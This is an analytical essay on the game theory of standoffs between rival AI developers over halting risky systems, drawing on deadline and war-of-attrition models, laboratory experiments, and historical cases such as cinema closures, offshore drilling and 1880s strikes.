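If X is 400 for the cautious developer and 100 for the careless one, and J is 5 for both, the careless developer stops considering a halt 4.9 months before the date and the cautious one 1.2 months before. Between those two points, the cautious developer knows its rival will never halt, so it halts. Backward reasoning like that in the volunteer's dilemma then leads it to halt on the first day, even if the date is a year away. Both wait for the date only if it is less than 1.2 months away.

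When players don't know each other's payoffs, they can again end up waiting. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) describes Ponsati's (1995) model of a war of attrition, in which each player privately knows how much it would lose by conceding. If these losses are large enough, neither player concedes before the deadline.

The earlier example, with hidden disaster losses from 0 to 200, gives a similar result. If a joint halt worth 5 is less than 2.5 months away, even the most worried developer would rather wait for it. If the joint halt is 12 months away, developers with an X above 87 plan to halt during the first 6.4 months, and the rest wait for the joint halt. The chance of disaster is then 3.7 percent, compared with 4.4 percent when no joint halt is scheduled.

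Other reasons for holding out don't depend on danger. According to Damiano and colleagues, Yildiz (2004) finds that bargainers wait until close to a deadline if each is too optimistic about how strong its position will be then. In a game by Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), each side has a private deadline and concedes nothing until that deadline, when it concedes everything. Two developers might behave this way if each knew only when its own funding would run out, although a growing risk of disaster would give them a reason to stop earlier.

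### When a longer deadline is better

A distant date does not help the developers in the running example, because they already know everything relevant about each other. Damiano and colleagues study a case where waiting reveals useful information.

In their model, two players must choose between two proposals. Each prefers its own proposal and is the only one who knows whether that proposal is good or bad, but both would choose a good proposal over a bad one if they could share what they know. Both lose by waiting, and if neither concedes by the deadline, a coin toss decides. One of their examples is two firms choosing a common technical standard, where each knows more about the weaknesses of its own design than it can easily explain.

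Two AI developers might face the same problem if they agree that only one of their systems should keep running but disagree about which. Suppose a reliable system is worth 2 to each developer, an unreliable one is worth nothing, and a developer gets an extra 1 if its own system survives. At most one system is reliable. Each month of delay lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1. A developer whose own system is unreliable starts out 70 percent sure that the other system is unreliable too.

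A developer with a reliable system never concedes. One with an unreliable system halts it at a random time, and becomes more willing to halt as the rival holds out, because the rival's persistence suggests that its system really is reliable. Near the deadline, concessions stop. What follows depends on how much time the developers had:

| Deadline | What happens | Effect of a slightly longer deadline |
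|---|---|---|
| Under 2 months | Nobody concedes, and a coin toss decides | Harmful |
| 2 to 5.1 months | Some concede early, then nobody does, and a coin toss decides | Helpful |
| 5.1 to 7.6 months | Some concede early, then nobody does until the deadline, when some do | Helpful |
| 7.6 to 12 months | As above, but every remaining developer with an unreliable system concedes at the deadline | Harmful |
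| Over 12 months | The standoff ends before the deadline | None |

Damiano and colleagues call it deadlock when players stop conceding for good, and stalling when they stop but start again at the deadline. Time spent on early concessions is valuable if the alternative is deadlock, because deadlock ends in a coin toss that may leave the wrong system running. That time is mostly wasted if a developer with an unreliable system will concede at the deadline anyway.

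The best deadline in this example is 7.6 months, which gives the developers an average payoff of 1.05, compared with 0.96 from tossing a coin immediately. The greater the initial conflict, the longer the best deadline, until the conflict is so great that an immediate coin toss is better. Damiano and colleagues note that Virginia requires couples to separate for a year before a divorce if they are disputing custody or support of a child, but only six months if they aren't.

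Their results also hold when delay reduces the value of an agreement by a constant percentage, which has the same mathematical form as a constant risk of losing everything. But their calculation counts only the two players' payoffs, so a government concerned about the risk of disaster to everyone else would choose a shorter deadline.

### A date after which running is punished

The effect of a punishment depends on who would receive it. In the running example, if a government will fine any developer that hasn't halted by the date, even if its rival has, a fine of more than 5 is enough to make both developers halt. The date then works like a joint halt with J = 5, and neither halts in the 4.9 months before it.

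A government might instead punish the developers only if neither has halted by the deadline. Suppose each would then get a payoff of −100, while a developer that halts at the last moment gets 0 whatever its rival does. The developers then face a one-shot volunteer's dilemma at the deadline. If the rival keeps running with probability p, running on is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which equals the payoff from halting when p is 9.1 percent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each developer runs on with that probability, so both run past the deadline 0.8 percent of the time.

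Reaching the deadline is worth 0 to each developer, the same as halting earlier, so neither has a reason to hold out for it. Each continues to halt at a rate of 10 percent a month. If the deadline is three months away, about half of all standoffs reach it, and in almost all of those at least one developer halts at that point. The chance of disaster before the deadline is 2.2 percent, and the chance that both developers run past it is 0.4 percent.

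Damiano and colleagues state that, in general, players make no concessions for a period before a deadline whenever they expect more from reaching it than from conceding. For example, if halting together at the last moment is worth 5 to each developer instead of 0, each runs past the deadline only 4.8 percent of the time. But no developer halts in the 4.7 months before the last moment, because each expects more from waiting for it.

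These calculations assume a definite last moment to decide, such as a midnight deadline by which each developer must file its decision. Hendricks and colleagues show that without one, a penalty at the end date rules out the mixed equilibrium. If time is continuous, a developer can always wait slightly longer and still halt before the penalty, so the rivals have no final round in which to randomise. The only equilibria left are those in which one side halts immediately.

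### Deadlines and a reputation for stubbornness

A developer might also use an approaching deadline to convince its rival that it will never halt. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) extends Abreu and Gul's model of stubborn bargainers to a deadline that arrives at an uncertain time. The 2011 standoff over the US debt ceiling had a major influence on Fanning, according to Brown University's profile of the economist, *Jack Fanning*.

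In Fanning's model, the deadline could arrive at any time up to a known latest date, and both sides lose if they miss it. According to *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), when the stubborn types make fixed demands, many deals happen at the very start and many close to the latest date, with few in between, and some pairs never agree. Concession rates rise and fall with the loss from delay, which grows rapidly as the latest date approaches.

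A version of the running example behaves the same way near the end, even without stubborn types. Suppose a regulator will shut down both systems at some time in the next 12 months, with every date equally likely, and this will leave each developer with −5. Each developer's concession rate rises from 14 percent a month at the start to 60 percent a month when one month is left. The chance of disaster falls to 2.4 percent.

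If the shutdown instead leaves each developer with 5, the pattern reverses. Each halts at a rate of only 6 percent a month at the start, and nobody halts in the last 9.8 months. The date is equally uncertain in both cases, but the developers now wait for the shutdown because it ends well for them, rather than hurrying to halt before it.

A known deadline can have the same effect as an uncertain one if halting takes an unpredictable amount of time. In a supplement to his paper, Fanning considers deals that take an unpredictable time to carry out, such as player transfers between sports teams that fall through if the paperwork misses a midnight deadline. Deals still cluster near the deadline. A developer that needs between a day and a month to shut down its systems safely would face a growing risk of missing the deadline, and should start sooner than one that could switch them off in an hour.

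In Abreu and Gul's open-ended game, the more patient side gets the better deal. In Fanning's model, when committed types are very rare and demand fixed shares, the outcome instead approaches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide a gain based on how each side values it and what each would get without an agreement. Patience no longer matters because the bargaining continues until the deadline is close, when the danger of missing it outweighs the ordinary losses from delay.

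Rivals set some deadlines themselves. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* finds that if one side in a reputational model can influence the deadline, the deal becomes efficient and bargaining power shifts towards that side. But a fixed end date can encourage dangerous bluffing. *Building reputation at the edge of the cliff* finds that when one side tries to build a reputation before the end, players leave their moves to the last minute and risk a bad outcome. When both sides do so, there is always substantial delay.

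### Events that could happen at any time

An outside trigger such as a serious accident or a regulator's order may have no latest date. Suppose a trigger arrives at a constant rate σ, stops both systems, and leaves each developer with J. A developer is indifferent between halting and waiting when

hV + σ(J − L) = λX, so h = (λX − σ(J − L))/V.

If this formula gives a negative number, nobody halts voluntarily and h is zero. The chance that disaster comes before a halt or the trigger is λ/(λ + σ + 2h).

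With J = 5 and σ = 10 percent a month, each developer's concession rate falls from 10 to 5 percent a month. Their combined rate falls by 10 percentage points, which cancels the 10 points the trigger adds to the rate at which standoffs end safely. Of every 21 standoffs, the trigger now ends ten, a voluntary halt ends ten, and one still ends in disaster, so the trigger replaces half the voluntary halts without reducing the risk of disaster.

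At σ = 20 percent a month, neither rival halts voluntarily before the trigger arrives, so only a faster trigger can lower the chance of disaster, which is still 4.8 percent. At σ = 50 percent, the average wait for the trigger is two months and the chance of disaster is 2.0 percent.

| Payoff to each developer when the trigger arrives | σ = 10% a month | σ = 20% a month | σ = 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
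| 8 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| −5 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

An unpleasant trigger works better because it speeds up voluntary halts. If it leaves both developers with a payoff of −5 and arrives at a rate of 10 percent a month, each developer's concession rate rises to 15 percent, and the chance of disaster falls to 2.4 percent. Most of these standoffs end before the trigger arrives, so a regulator could have a large effect even if it rarely had to issue an order.

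If a government compensated both developers for a forced halt, they would be less likely to resist the order but also less willing to halt before it. Choosing one developer by lot to halt and letting the other continue has the same problem. Each then has an even chance of 0 or 10, so the incentives are the same as with J = 5.

Damiano and colleagues find that a random ending does not help in their model either. If the negotiation could break off at a constant rate, with a coin toss then deciding the outcome, the best rate would be either zero or so high that the decision is immediate. In the example with reliable and unreliable systems, nobody concedes if the average wait for the coin toss is under two months. A constant rate never creates a last moment at which players who have been stalling change their minds. They did not study a rate that changes over time, but they suspect a sudden jump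 would restore some of the deadline behaviour.

This may also explain why theorists disagree about uncertain deadlines. Yildiz finds that uncertainty about the date removes the last-minute rush, while Fanning finds a rush even with an uncertain date. In Yildiz's model, bargainers wait for a final moment when each expects to have the advantage, and an uncertain date removes that moment. In Fanning's, they try to avoid a damaging ending that becomes almost certain as the latest date approaches.

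### When rivals expect an extension

A deadline affects the developers only if they believe in it. Suppose a government announces that a joint halt, worth 5 to each developer, will begin in three months. The developers think the government will enforce the date with probability p, and otherwise they expect an open-ended standoff. An open-ended standoff is worth 0 to each of them, so reaching the date is worth 5p.

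The chance of disaster is 3.0 percent if p is 100 percent and 3.9 percent if p is 80 percent. Once p falls below about 61 percent, the announcement has no effect on the total risk, which returns to 4.8 percent. The developers still have some reason to wait for the date, but the danger after a likely extension cancels the benefit.

The outcome is worse if the developers believe each new date. If the government keeps announcing a joint halt three months away and enforces only the fourth date, neither developer halts voluntarily during that year. The chance of disaster is then 11.3 percent, more than twice what it would have been if the government had announced nothing.

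A punishment also deters less when developers doubt it will be enforced. In the last-moment game with a penalty of 100 for both, suppose the developers think enforcement is 50 percent likely. Each then runs past the deadline 17 percent of the time, and both do so 2.8 percent of the time. If they think enforcement is 10 percent likely, each runs past the deadline half the time, and both do so a quarter of the time. This doubt can be reasonable, because once both developers have missed the deadline, a government that would also suffer from the punishment has a reason to give them more time.

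The developers themselves might prefer an earlier deadline. Damiano and colleagues point out that players who have stopped making concessions would gain by skipping straight to the deadline. In the running example, waiting for a joint halt 4.9 months away is worth 0 to each developer, while halting together immediately is worth 5. But if both expected to agree on an earlier date at that point, they would stop making concessions even sooner, and would then want to bring the date forward again. Repeating this argument leads to a joint halt on the first day. Doubt about whether the other side has really halted may prevent this in practice.

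Some flexibility can be useful in other kinds of bargaining. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina study a seller who commits to a demand but can take back part of the commitment, in a negotiation where a deadline might arise at random. If the seller can take back enough of it, the two sides agree immediately instead of delaying. This result is about flexible demands and doesn't suggest that a government should be flexible about the date.

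### Warnings that don't end the standoff

A frightening accident may leave both systems running but change what the developers believe about the hazard rate. If the hazard really has risen and both developers know it, they halt sooner, but the chance of disaster stays the same, as in the basic model. Expecting such a warning doesn't change how the developers behave beforehand, because the standoff is worth 0 to each of them before and after the warning.

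A warning reduces the total risk if the developers were underestimating the hazard. Even a false alarm can help. If an accident makes both developers think the hazard is 3 percent a month when it is really 1 percent, they halt sooner, and the chance of disaster falls to 1.6 percent.

Warnings can also cause delay when rivals expect them to favour one side. Fanning (2018), in *No compromise*, models bargainers who don't yet know how costly delay will become for each of them. They may demand almost everything and then wait, and only news about those costs ends the deadlock. Fanning and Wolitzky give the example of parties in a divided legislature waiting for an election that could change how costly it is for each to hold out.

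Two AI developers might also wait for the results of a safety test. Suppose each is equally likely to have more to fear, the test will show which one does, and that developer will then halt at once. Each developer has an even chance of getting 0 or 10 when the results arrive, for an average of 5. So neither halts in the 4.9 months before the results, just as if both were waiting for a joint halt.

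In Fanning's model, a bargainer that offers a compromise to avoid this delay makes waiting more attractive to its opponent. The opponent can fall back on the offer if the news is bad, while still hoping to win everything if it is good.

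## Laboratory experiments on waiting, volunteering and deadlines

Outsiders rarely know what an AI developer would lose by halting, so they can't easily check whether it halts when the theory predicts. In a laboratory, experimenters set the players' costs and prizes, calculate when each player should give way, and compare that with what people do. In most of these experiments, players lose a little money for every second they wait, and this loss represents the danger in an AI standoff.

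### How long people hold out

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of firms leaving a market on 190 people at two American universities. Each person played 20 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. Two players started each round sharing a market that paid each of them 100 points a second. If one left, the other then received 400 points a second. Staying also cost points every second, at a rate that varied between players and that only the player concerned knew. Someone with a cost of 250 therefore lost 150 points a second while sharing the market and gained 150 a second once alone. Each round had a 1 percent chance of ending every second.

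In half of the sessions, costs ranged from 95 to 405, so only 1.6 percent of players could make a profit while sharing the market. In the other half, costs ranged from 40 to 460, and 14 percent could do so. A player who makes a profit while sharing never has a reason to leave. The model predicts that opponents will give up sooner when such players are more common. A player with a cost of 250 should leave after 30 seconds in the narrow range and 23 seconds in the wide one, according to its formula.

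The players came very close to these predictions. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero in the last ten rounds, and earnings were about what the model predicted. Players left sooner when costs came from the wide range. This supports the idea that people give way faster to a rival who might never stop, at least when leaving ends their own losses.

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) found that people gave up earlier than theory predicts. They ran several versions of the game with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim, most of whom played 24 rounds. The player who held out longer won 100 points, worth half a euro, and both players paid for every second the contest lasted. In the main version, each player had a private cost of between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second. The theory predicts that a player with a cost of 3.3 points will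 hold out for 18 seconds. On average, players held out for about 18 percent less time than predicted, or about 15 seconds for that player. Together, the two players in a contest spent about 21 percent less on waiting than predicted.

The same two people usually played six rounds together, but Hörisch and Kirchkamp found no significant difference when they changed the pairs after every round. So there is little evidence that the contests were short because pairs learned to keep them that way. The players' behaviour didn't move towards the prediction with practice either.

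Risk aversion is another possible explanation, because a cautious player will pay less for an uncertain chance of winning. It should have the same effect when players choose their maximum waiting time in advance, but in that version they chose times only 8 percent below the prediction, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Hörisch and Kirchkamp don't know why people might give up sooner when they watch their costs rise. The ranges of error for the two versions overlap, so the difference may not be real.

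In a first-price all-pay auction, each bidder pays its full bid whether or not it wins. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier experiments with these auctions, and in four of them people bid more than predicted. A developer's spending on data centres is more like an all-pay auction than a war of attrition, because quitting early doesn't recover the money. People who overspend to enter a race might still be quick to leave the standoff that follows.

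Unlike in the other study, everyone in the Mannheim game lost money by waiting, so the game also has equilibria in which one player leaves immediately. These could shorten the average contest, but that seems an unlikely explanation because the players were anonymous and drew new costs every round, so nothing marked one of them as the person who should leave.

Neither study found that people held out much longer than the theory predicts. If both developers in the running example planned to wait 18 percent less than predicted, the chance of disaster would fall from 4.8 to 3.9 percent.

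### Whether the player with more to lose gives way first

In the market experiment, the player with the higher cost left first in 76 percent of pairs and the player with the lower cost in 18 percent. In the other 6 percent, the round ended before either player left. In the model, the player with the higher cost always leaves first, and players almost always followed this order when their costs were far apart. Most of the exceptions were in pairs with similar costs, where a small error by either player was enough to change the order.

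The players in Mannheim also gave up sooner when their costs were higher, although most reacted less strongly than predicted. A developer that privately fears disaster more than its rival would therefore probably halt first. These experiments don't test the paradox in which the more worried side outlasts the other, because that equilibrium requires each side to know the other's payoffs.

Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, studied groups of three in which everyone knew everyone's costs and any member could end the waiting by volunteering. Backward reasoning identifies one person in each group who should volunteer at once. According to Oprea and colleagues, that person volunteered only 41 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if one of the three were chosen at random.

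Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the players did not see the predicted outcome as the obvious way to play. Their data generally fit an account in which people could not predict what the others would do and tried to get the best average payoff. That may also explain why private costs produced a more orderly result. A player who knows only their own cost can follow a simple rule, such as leaving early when the cost is high, while backward reasoning works only if the player trusts two other people to reason the same way to the end.

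Experiments have given mixed support to Diekmann's suggestion that the person with the lowest cost will usually volunteer. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reanalyses the data from Diekmann's 1993 experiment and adds new treatments, including a three-person game. People with lower costs volunteered more often in some treatments but not all. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, which studied pairs who played together many times, the lower-cost player was more likely to volunteer.

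The game with public costs therefore gives little support to predictions that the weaker side will halt immediately. Even if two developers published their full accounts and their estimates of the danger, each might still misjudge what the other would do next.

### Group size and the number of volunteers

Diekmann's model predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions in groups of 2 to 12 people. Everyone in a group received 1 if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2.

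As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups more often had at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. Mistakes pull everyone's choices towards an even split between volunteering and abstaining. They therefore lower the rate of volunteering in a group of two, where it would be 75 percent in the model without mistakes, and raise it in a group of 12, where it would be close to zero. Only one of those 12 people has to volunteer by mistake for the group to have a volunteer.

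The table compares the original equilibrium with the version that allows mistakes. The second version's volunteering rates come from *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a chapter that fits the model to the same data and gets almost the same rates as Goeree and colleagues. The chances of no volunteer follow from those rates.

| Group size | Volunteering rate, no mistakes | Volunteering rate, with mistakes | Chance of no volunteer, no mistakes | Chance of no volunteer, with mistakes |
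|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Mistakes don't fully explain the results, because participants differed from each other more than this model allows. Goeree and colleagues also tried versions of the model in which some people enjoy volunteering, or dislike volunteering when someone else already has.

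A company is unlikely to halt its main product by mistake, but it might halt for a reason unrelated to the standoff, such as bankruptcy or a lawsuit. Suppose this happens to each developer in the running example at a rate of 2 percent a month, and one halt still ends the danger. With five developers, the chance of disaster stays at 7.4 percent, because each developer halts less often on purpose. With ten developers, the unrelated halts are frequent enough that nobody halts on purpose, and the chance of disaster falls from 8.3 to 4.8 percent. With 20 developers, it is 2.4 percent. Adding rivals can therefore reduce the risk, as it did in the laboratory, but only if one halt is enough to protect everyone.

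### Volunteering when people can wait

Participants in that experiment had to decide without seeing what the others did. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, let participants wait to volunteer, up to a known final period. Everyone faced the same possible payoffs. The volunteer received less than the others, and everyone's payoff fell the longer the group waited.

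The group would have done best if one person had volunteered immediately. This happens in some equilibria, but the participants mostly failed to coordinate on one. They volunteered more readily when the cost was low, and on average they volunteered earlier than predicted. Some people were much more inclined than others to wait for someone else.

"Earlier than predicted" must refer to an equilibrium in which people volunteer at random times, since nobody can volunteer earlier than immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues judged the waits too long because they compared them with an equilibrium in which one person volunteers immediately. Both results fit people who give way sooner than the random-halting model predicts but don't reach the equilibrium with no wait. In an AI standoff, such people would face a risk above zero but below the 4.8 percent in the running example.

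*The Effect of Observability on Volunteers Dilemma* reports an experiment in which several people could contribute to a shared benefit over time. People were less likely to volunteer when they could watch each other, and the group was less likely to produce the benefit. However, groups took much longer to start when their members couldn't see what the others were doing.

This complicates the case for fast detection. If one halt protects everyone, good monitoring makes it easier to wait and see whether somebody else will halt. The experiment suggests that secrecy could make an eventual halt more likely but also delay it, and in an AI standoff the danger continues until someone halts.

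### Deadlines and failed agreements

Experiments with deadlines mostly study bargaining, where two people must agree on how to share some money before time runs out. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites an influential 1988 study by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker for the finding that agreements cluster near the deadline under a wide range of conditions. The terms of the agreements vary much more across conditions than their timing does.

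Gneezy and colleagues then designed a game in which a deadline should reverse the outcome. A proposer offers an opponent some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the opponent rejects the offer, the proposer must either raise it or end the game, leaving both with nothing. With no deadline, the opponent should keep rejecting offers until they reach 24 tokens, since the proposer would rather keep one token than none. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last moment, when the opponent has no time to demand more, and offer a single token.

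Ninety-six people from the Boston area, mostly students, played 25 games each, with either no deadline or a deadline of three minutes or one minute. The deadline moved the results in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the number of agreements that Gneezy and colleagues report.

| Condition | Predicted share for the opponent | Average share in agreements | Games without agreement | Last five games without agreement |
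|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 tokens | 13.3 tokens | 13% | 2% |
| Three minutes | 1 token | 11.5 tokens | 20% | 12% |
| One minute | 1 token | 10.5 tokens | 22% | 22% |

In theory, every game should end in an agreement. Experienced players nearly always agreed when there was no deadline, but with a one-minute deadline they still failed to agree in more than a fifth of the games after 20 games of practice.

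Some of the failures were deliberate. In the games with no deadline, opponents rejected an offer of 13 tokens, slightly more than half, 128 times, and in 25 of those cases the proposer ended the game and took nothing. These proposers apparently preferred no deal to offering even more. AI developers might likewise reject an unequal payment for halting, even if it would leave both better off. The basic model doesn't allow for a developer that would give up some of its own payoff to avoid a deal it considered unfair.

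In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, shorter deadlines also led more pairs to fail to agree, and this effect was stronger when their first proposals were further apart. Fewer of the agreements were equal splits when time was short. People's first proposals and concessions were much the same however little time they had.

This is a problem for the idea that a close deadline is safer than a distant one, because that idea assumes the joint halt will happen on time. If the developers must first agree on terms, such as who may inspect which data centre, a close deadline gives them less time to do so. A government that imposes the terms avoids this problem, though it still has to enforce them.

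### Small stakes and rare disasters

None of these experiments included anything like a disaster. When nobody volunteered in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, everyone still received 0.2. In half of the sessions of the market experiment, players could lose points, but they began each round with 25,000, worth about $8. Because the experimenters couldn't make participants pay their own money, they removed anyone who ran out of points, which happened only three times.

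Oprea and colleagues compared those sessions with others in which players never lost points but gave up a larger income by staying. They found no significant difference in when people left. This is useful evidence about small amounts, since many earlier experiments found that people react more strongly to losses than to missed gains. It can't show that a board of directors would treat the possible destruction of its company like any other cost.

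The form of the cost may matter even more than its size. In the laboratory, players saw their costs rise every second. In an AI standoff where the only cost of waiting is the risk of disaster, a developer that holds out usually loses nothing, but very rarely suffers a catastrophe. If players in Mannheim gave up early partly because they could watch their money disappear, developers might wait longer than those players did.

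Practice would also mislead players about the danger of waiting. Suppose students played the running example 20 times, with a 4.8 percent chance of disaster in each game. About 38 percent of them would never experience a disaster. They would have lost nothing by waiting and often won, so they would have good reason to wait longer next time. By contrast, behaviour in the market experiment closely matched theory among people who had already played ten rounds and had seen the costs of waiting in most of them.

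Players in a repeated game can also take turns volunteering, which they can't do in a single standoff. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, pairs with equal costs mostly did this. Rival developers could take turns halting if each halt were short and they expected to need many of them, but not if the first developer to halt permanently lost its place in the race.

The short games are another limit. Rounds in the market experiment lasted 100 seconds on average if nobody left, so Oprea and colleagues could estimate exit times only for roughly the top two-thirds of the cost range. They learned least about the people with the lowest costs, who hold out longest and correspond to the least worried developers. Those developers matter most in a long standoff.

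Results from students may not apply to other people either. *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) reports a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers. In theory and in the laboratory, individuals volunteer less in larger groups. These paid workers responded to incentives to leave the job to others, but they volunteered just as often in large teams as in small ones. Executives who answer to investors and governments differ from students in more ways than online workers do.

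In the experiments on waiting, the players also knew exactly what each second would cost them. AI developers have to estimate the hazard rate, and a shared mistake about it can change the total risk far more than the gap between theory and behaviour seen in Mannheim. If both developers in the running example believe the hazard rate is a tenth of its true level, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. Halting 18 percent earlier than the theory predicts, as the players in Mannheim did, lowers it only to 29 percent.

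## Recorded standoffs in markets, strikes, public budgets and nuclear testing

Real contests have the large stakes that laboratory games lack. Cinema owners have kept losing money in the hope that a competitor would close, and strikers have gone without wages for months. But researchers have to infer what each side stood to lose. In most of these contests, each side bore only its own losses and could escape them by giving way. Disputes over public budgets and nuclear tests are closer to an AI standoff because both sides shared the harm.

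### Cinemas in a shrinking market

Fewer than one in ten American households owned a television in 1950, but almost nine in ten did by 1960. Cinemas lost much of their audience. Nearly all had a single screen, so an owner couldn't cut back and had to stay open or close. Each owner could hope that a competitor would close first and its customers would go to the cinemas that remained.

Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, finds that rivalry between cinemas delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years beyond the dates that would have earned the industry the most. The 2013 working-paper version covers 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties between 1949 and 1955. Counties with only one cinema show how fast television alone drove owners out, which helps separate falling demand from the effect of rivals.

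Only 3.7 percent of the delay in closing cinemas, about five weeks, came from a war of attrition in the strict sense, in which owners stayed open at a loss because they didn't know how long their rivals could last. In counties with two cinemas, this part averaged eight weeks. The other 96.3 percent came from owners who still made a profit and so had no reason to close, even if closing would have helped the other cinemas by more than the owner would have lost.

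These waits were short partly because the losses kept growing as more people bought televisions. Takahashi calculates that if demand had stayed constant, owners would have waited at a loss for more than a year on average.

Most of the delay resembles that of a developer whose income covers its expected losses from disaster. Such a developer wouldn't halt even if it knew more about its rivals.

Takahashi's model assumes that the cinema owner with the most to gain from leaving goes first, but the records contain too little about individual cinemas to test this. They do show that in about three-quarters of the counties with at least two closures, the first two were less than two years apart. Owners waiting for each other to close would produce this pattern, because waiting delays the first closure in a two-cinema town but not the second. A sudden local fall in demand would produce it too.

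### Oil leases that expire

Companies that bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had a different reason to wait. A well on one tract gave the owners of nearby tracts free information about whether they were likely to find oil. Giving way in this contest meant paying for a well whose result would also help the neighbours. The US government took back any lease on which the owner had not started exploring within five years.

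Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, followed 2,255 leases sold between 1954 and 1979. The table shows the share of the remaining undrilled leases that owners drilled in each year. It groups leases by how many the government sold in the same area in the same year. The figures for small areas are calculated from the paper's counts.

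| Year of the lease | Areas with 10 leases or fewer | Areas with more than 20 leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

The quarterly figures for all the leases show the rush more clearly. The drilling rate fell until the twelfth quarter, rose slowly, then jumped in the nineteenth and peaked in the twentieth, which was the last. Owners let 24.3 percent of the leases go without drilling.

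The early fall occurred because owners drilled the most promising tracts first, as measured by what they had paid for them, so the remaining tracts were worse. That can't explain the rise at the end, when the tracts being drilled turned out to be even poorer. Most owners weren't waiting for a better price either, since oil and gas prices barely changed for most of the period.

Hendricks and Porter explain the rise with a war of attrition. An owner who waits past the last quarter of a worthwhile lease loses it. Before then, the owner weighs the cost of another quarter's delay against the chance of learning from a neighbour. Hendricks and Porter put the average value of a drilled tract at $3.65 million in 1972 dollars, so at an interest rate of 1 percent a quarter, delay cost about $36,500. A neighbour's result could save the owner from wasting $1.5 million on a dry well about half the time,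 so it was worth about $750,000.

Dividing the first figure by the second, the same calculation that gives the concession rate in the basic model, gives a drilling rate of about 5 percent a quarter for each owner. At that rate, two neighbours have about a 15 percent chance of both waiting until the final quarter, when both may drill even though one well would be enough.

A single company that owned all the leases in an area would have drilled one early and used the result to decide whether to drill the rest. Separate owners may have done something similar where there were very few of them. Drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65 percent of the small areas, which had three leases on average, but in only 7 of the 30 areas with more than 20 leases.

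Hendricks and Porter suggest that larger groups failed to coordinate partly because a company would have had to reveal how it interpreted its seismic data, giving up an advantage in future auctions. AI developers could face the same problem if they had to disclose valuable research to agree on who should halt.

### Wage strikes in the 1880s

On 23 June 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley went on strike against a wage cut. The mine owners thought the miners couldn't hold out for long and at first just waited. The miners held out for almost nine months and then accepted the owners' terms.

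In *Wage strikes in 1880s America* (2008), Geraghty and Wiseman tested whether these strikes fit a war of attrition in which neither side knows the other's costs. The 2007 version of the paper uses 1,108 strikes from a US government survey covering 1881 to 1886. Half of them ended within 11 days. During a strike, the firm lost output and the workers lost wages, so each side bore a separate loss.

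The side that lost more by waiting tended to give way. Strikers won less often where local unemployment was high, and more often in warm weather or where other jobs paid well. If unskilled workers in the area earned an extra ten cents a day, the strikers' chance of winning was about four percentage points higher. A strike by the whole workforce cost the firm more than a strike by half of it, and the strikers' chance of winning was about nine points higher.

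These results are evidence against the paradox in which the side with more to lose outlasts the other. Geraghty and Wiseman point out that when both sides' costs are known, the war of attrition model predicts the opposite of what they found. The strike results therefore match those of the laboratory experiments on private costs. Strikes also lasted longer when more money was at stake and when the two sides were evenly matched, as the model predicts.

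Card and Olson's *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes* covers about 2,000 disputes from the same years and finds that the chance of a union victory fell as a strike went on. *What Did Unions Do*, a study of Canadian strikes from 1901 to 1914, finds that the model that best explains a strike depends on what the strike was about.

Fewer than 9 percent of American strikes ended in compromise in the early 1880s, compared with 36 percent between 1938 and 1941. One reason was that offering a compromise could look like weakness. When a union representative asked about terms during an 1886 strike at a New Haven foundry, the employers insisted on unconditional surrender, and the strikers gave in later that day.

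Geraghty and Wiseman give three other reasons: neither side trusted the other to keep an agreement, there was no impartial arbitrator, and there was little profit to share. They argue that compromise became more common as prices and profits rose and as governments offered arbitration. Their evidence for this is mostly historical, and several of these changes happened at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

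### Delayed budget reforms

A government can stop a growing deficit or high inflation by raising taxes, but someone has to pay them. In 1991 the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen modelled delays in raising them as a war of attrition between two political groups. Each can block a reform, and each hopes the other will accept the larger share of the taxes. The debt and inflation harm both groups until one gives way. This is closer to a shared danger than a strike is, although the damage builds steadily rather than coming as a sudden disaster.

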